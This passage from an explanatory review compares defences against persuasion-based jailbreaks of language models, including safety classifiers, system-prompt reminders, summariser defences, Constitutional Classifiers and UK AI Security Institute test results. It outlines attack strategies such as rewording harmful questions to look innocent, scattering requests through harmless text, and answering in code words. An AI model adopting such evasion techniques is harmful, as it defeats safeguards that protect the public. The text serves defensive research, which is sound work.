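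Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini show that a capable model can resist persuasion fairly well. OpenAI trained o1-mini to reason about the company's safety rules, and Xu and colleagues think this kind of training, along with extensive testing by outside attackers, explains much of the improvement in recent models. They can't separate these causes because the developers changed several things at once. The table also doesn't support a simple rule about capability, since DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B were among the strongest open models of their time, but persuasion worked on them about as often as on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

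Separate defences can also be weak against persuasion. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, stopped at least 95% of the otherwise successful attacks that used random edits or reversed text, on both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. It stopped only about a third of those that used persuasion. A safety reminder in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) stopped 94% of otherwise successful persuasive attacks on Llama 3 8B but only 1% on Mistral 7B. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's weaker safety training, which left little for the reminder to reinforce.

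One defence stopped every persuasive attack on both models by examining their internal activations. However, the researchers checked its side effects mainly on mathematics and logic problems, which don't measure how often it would block honest users who give reasons for their requests. Similar detectors failed on such users in tests by Mishra and colleagues.

### Defences designed for persuasion

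Zeng and colleagues built three defences. In the simplest, they told the model in a one-sentence system prompt that it was not easily persuaded and knew right from wrong. The other two used a second model to summarise each prompt, so that the target model received only the core request, without the persuasion. For one of these, they asked GPT-4 to write the summary. For the other, they trained GPT-3.5 on pairs of persuasive prompts and the plain requests behind them, and mixed in harmless prompts so that it wouldn't summarise every prompt as a harmful request.

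The table gives the share of 50 requests that still succeeded within ten trials. MT-bench is a test of helpfulness in conversation, scored out of 10.

| Defence | Llama-2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's MT-bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| System prompt | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by trained GPT-3.5 | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

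The trained summariser nearly eliminated the attack on all three models. It worked because the models already refused most plain requests, so removing the persuasive argument was enough. But it also lowered GPT-4's helpfulness score by more than two points, because summaries drop honest users' reasons along with dishonest users' excuses.

With the system prompt in place, persuasion still worked on 19 of 50 requests to GPT-4 but only 6 of 50 to GPT-3.5. That gap of 26 percentage points, plus or minus about 16, is unlikely to be due to chance. The original claim rested on a difference of one request, so this gap is better evidence that GPT-4 was harder to protect from persuasion.

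The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may also exist because GPT-3.5 reacted to the instruction by refusing more of everything, including harmless requests. Zeng and colleagues measured helpfulness only on GPT-4, so their results can't rule this out. The two models also did about equally badly with GPT-4's summaries and about equally well with the trained summariser, which suggests that the gap has more to do with how each model used the system prompt.

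These defences also worked against other attacks. The system prompt cut the success rate of the gibberish suffixes on GPT-3.5 from 86% to zero, and the trained summariser kept both the suffixes and PAIR to 8% or less on every model. Zeng and colleagues suggest that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion. A simpler explanation is that a summary removes anything wrapped around a request, whether an argument or a string of nonsense. The researchers didn't test the summariser against an attacker who knew about it and wrote prompts to survive it.

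### Classifiers that guard the model from outside

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model without safety training uses it to generate thousands of example requests and answers, which the researchers translate, reword and disguise with known jailbreaks. They use these examples to train one classifier that checks what the user sends and another that checks the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop an answer halfway.

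This should help against persuasion, because the second classifier checks the answer itself, whatever reason the user gave for asking. In the first test, about 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a single method that answered all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it unusable.

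An improved version, which covered chemical weapons, was much more practical. It cut the success rate of an automated set of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more for harmless questions about chemistry.

On a sample of prompts from the human testers, ordinary safety training reduced the success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding both of the prototype's classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because testers had often changed the question to get past the classifiers. Rewording a harmful question to look innocent was one of their two most successful strategies, and a similar approach is common in persuasive prompts. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the resulting answers were less useful than their scores implied.

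They also trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones detected more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. A developer willing to pay for a larger classifier can therefore strengthen this safeguard as the model grows.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced that cost in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first found two gaps in the earlier design: attackers could scatter parts of a request through harmless text, or have the model answer in code words that looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. A new classifier that reads the question and answer together made both tricks harder. To save money, the final system sends only suspicious conversations to this classifier.

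A serious weakness, in the next table, is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
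| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is large, and the final system refuses only about one ordinary request in 2,000. The gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were as weak as the earlier design, testers would find about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The refusal rate also fell less than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of requests.

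The first stage of the final system is a simple classifier that takes the guarded model's activations as input. It adds almost no computation, because the model already produces those activations. On about 7,000 recorded attempts, an early version did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together did better than either alone.

Such a guard comes closer to the "safety-capability parity" that researchers called for in 2023, since it can use all of the model's abilities, including the ability to read codes and languages that a smaller guard might not be able to read. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

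These systems cover only weapons of mass destruction, so none of them protects against persuasion in general. Widening the constitution to topics such as fraud, where persuasion worked best on GPT-3.5, would be harder. Ordinary users ask about these topics much more often, and the line between harmful and harmless is less clear.

### What the UK's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of government tests on more than 30 advanced systems released up to October 2025. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for every system whose safeguards they tested.

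Some systems had become much harder to break. The report compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort. The comparison measures the attacker's effort directly, as a test of whether safety training keeps up should, but it covers only two unnamed models in one of the best-defended subjects.

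Progress was slower elsewhere. Simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems, and the same model was often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects than on biology. Open models were even harder to protect, because anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its trained refusals and turn off any filters.

The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them. It found no strong evidence that greater capability alone makes a system more resistant to attack. In data from a public contest to attack AI agents, models' scores on a graduate-level science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). The institute adds that a more capable system can even be easier to attack if its defences don't improve too.
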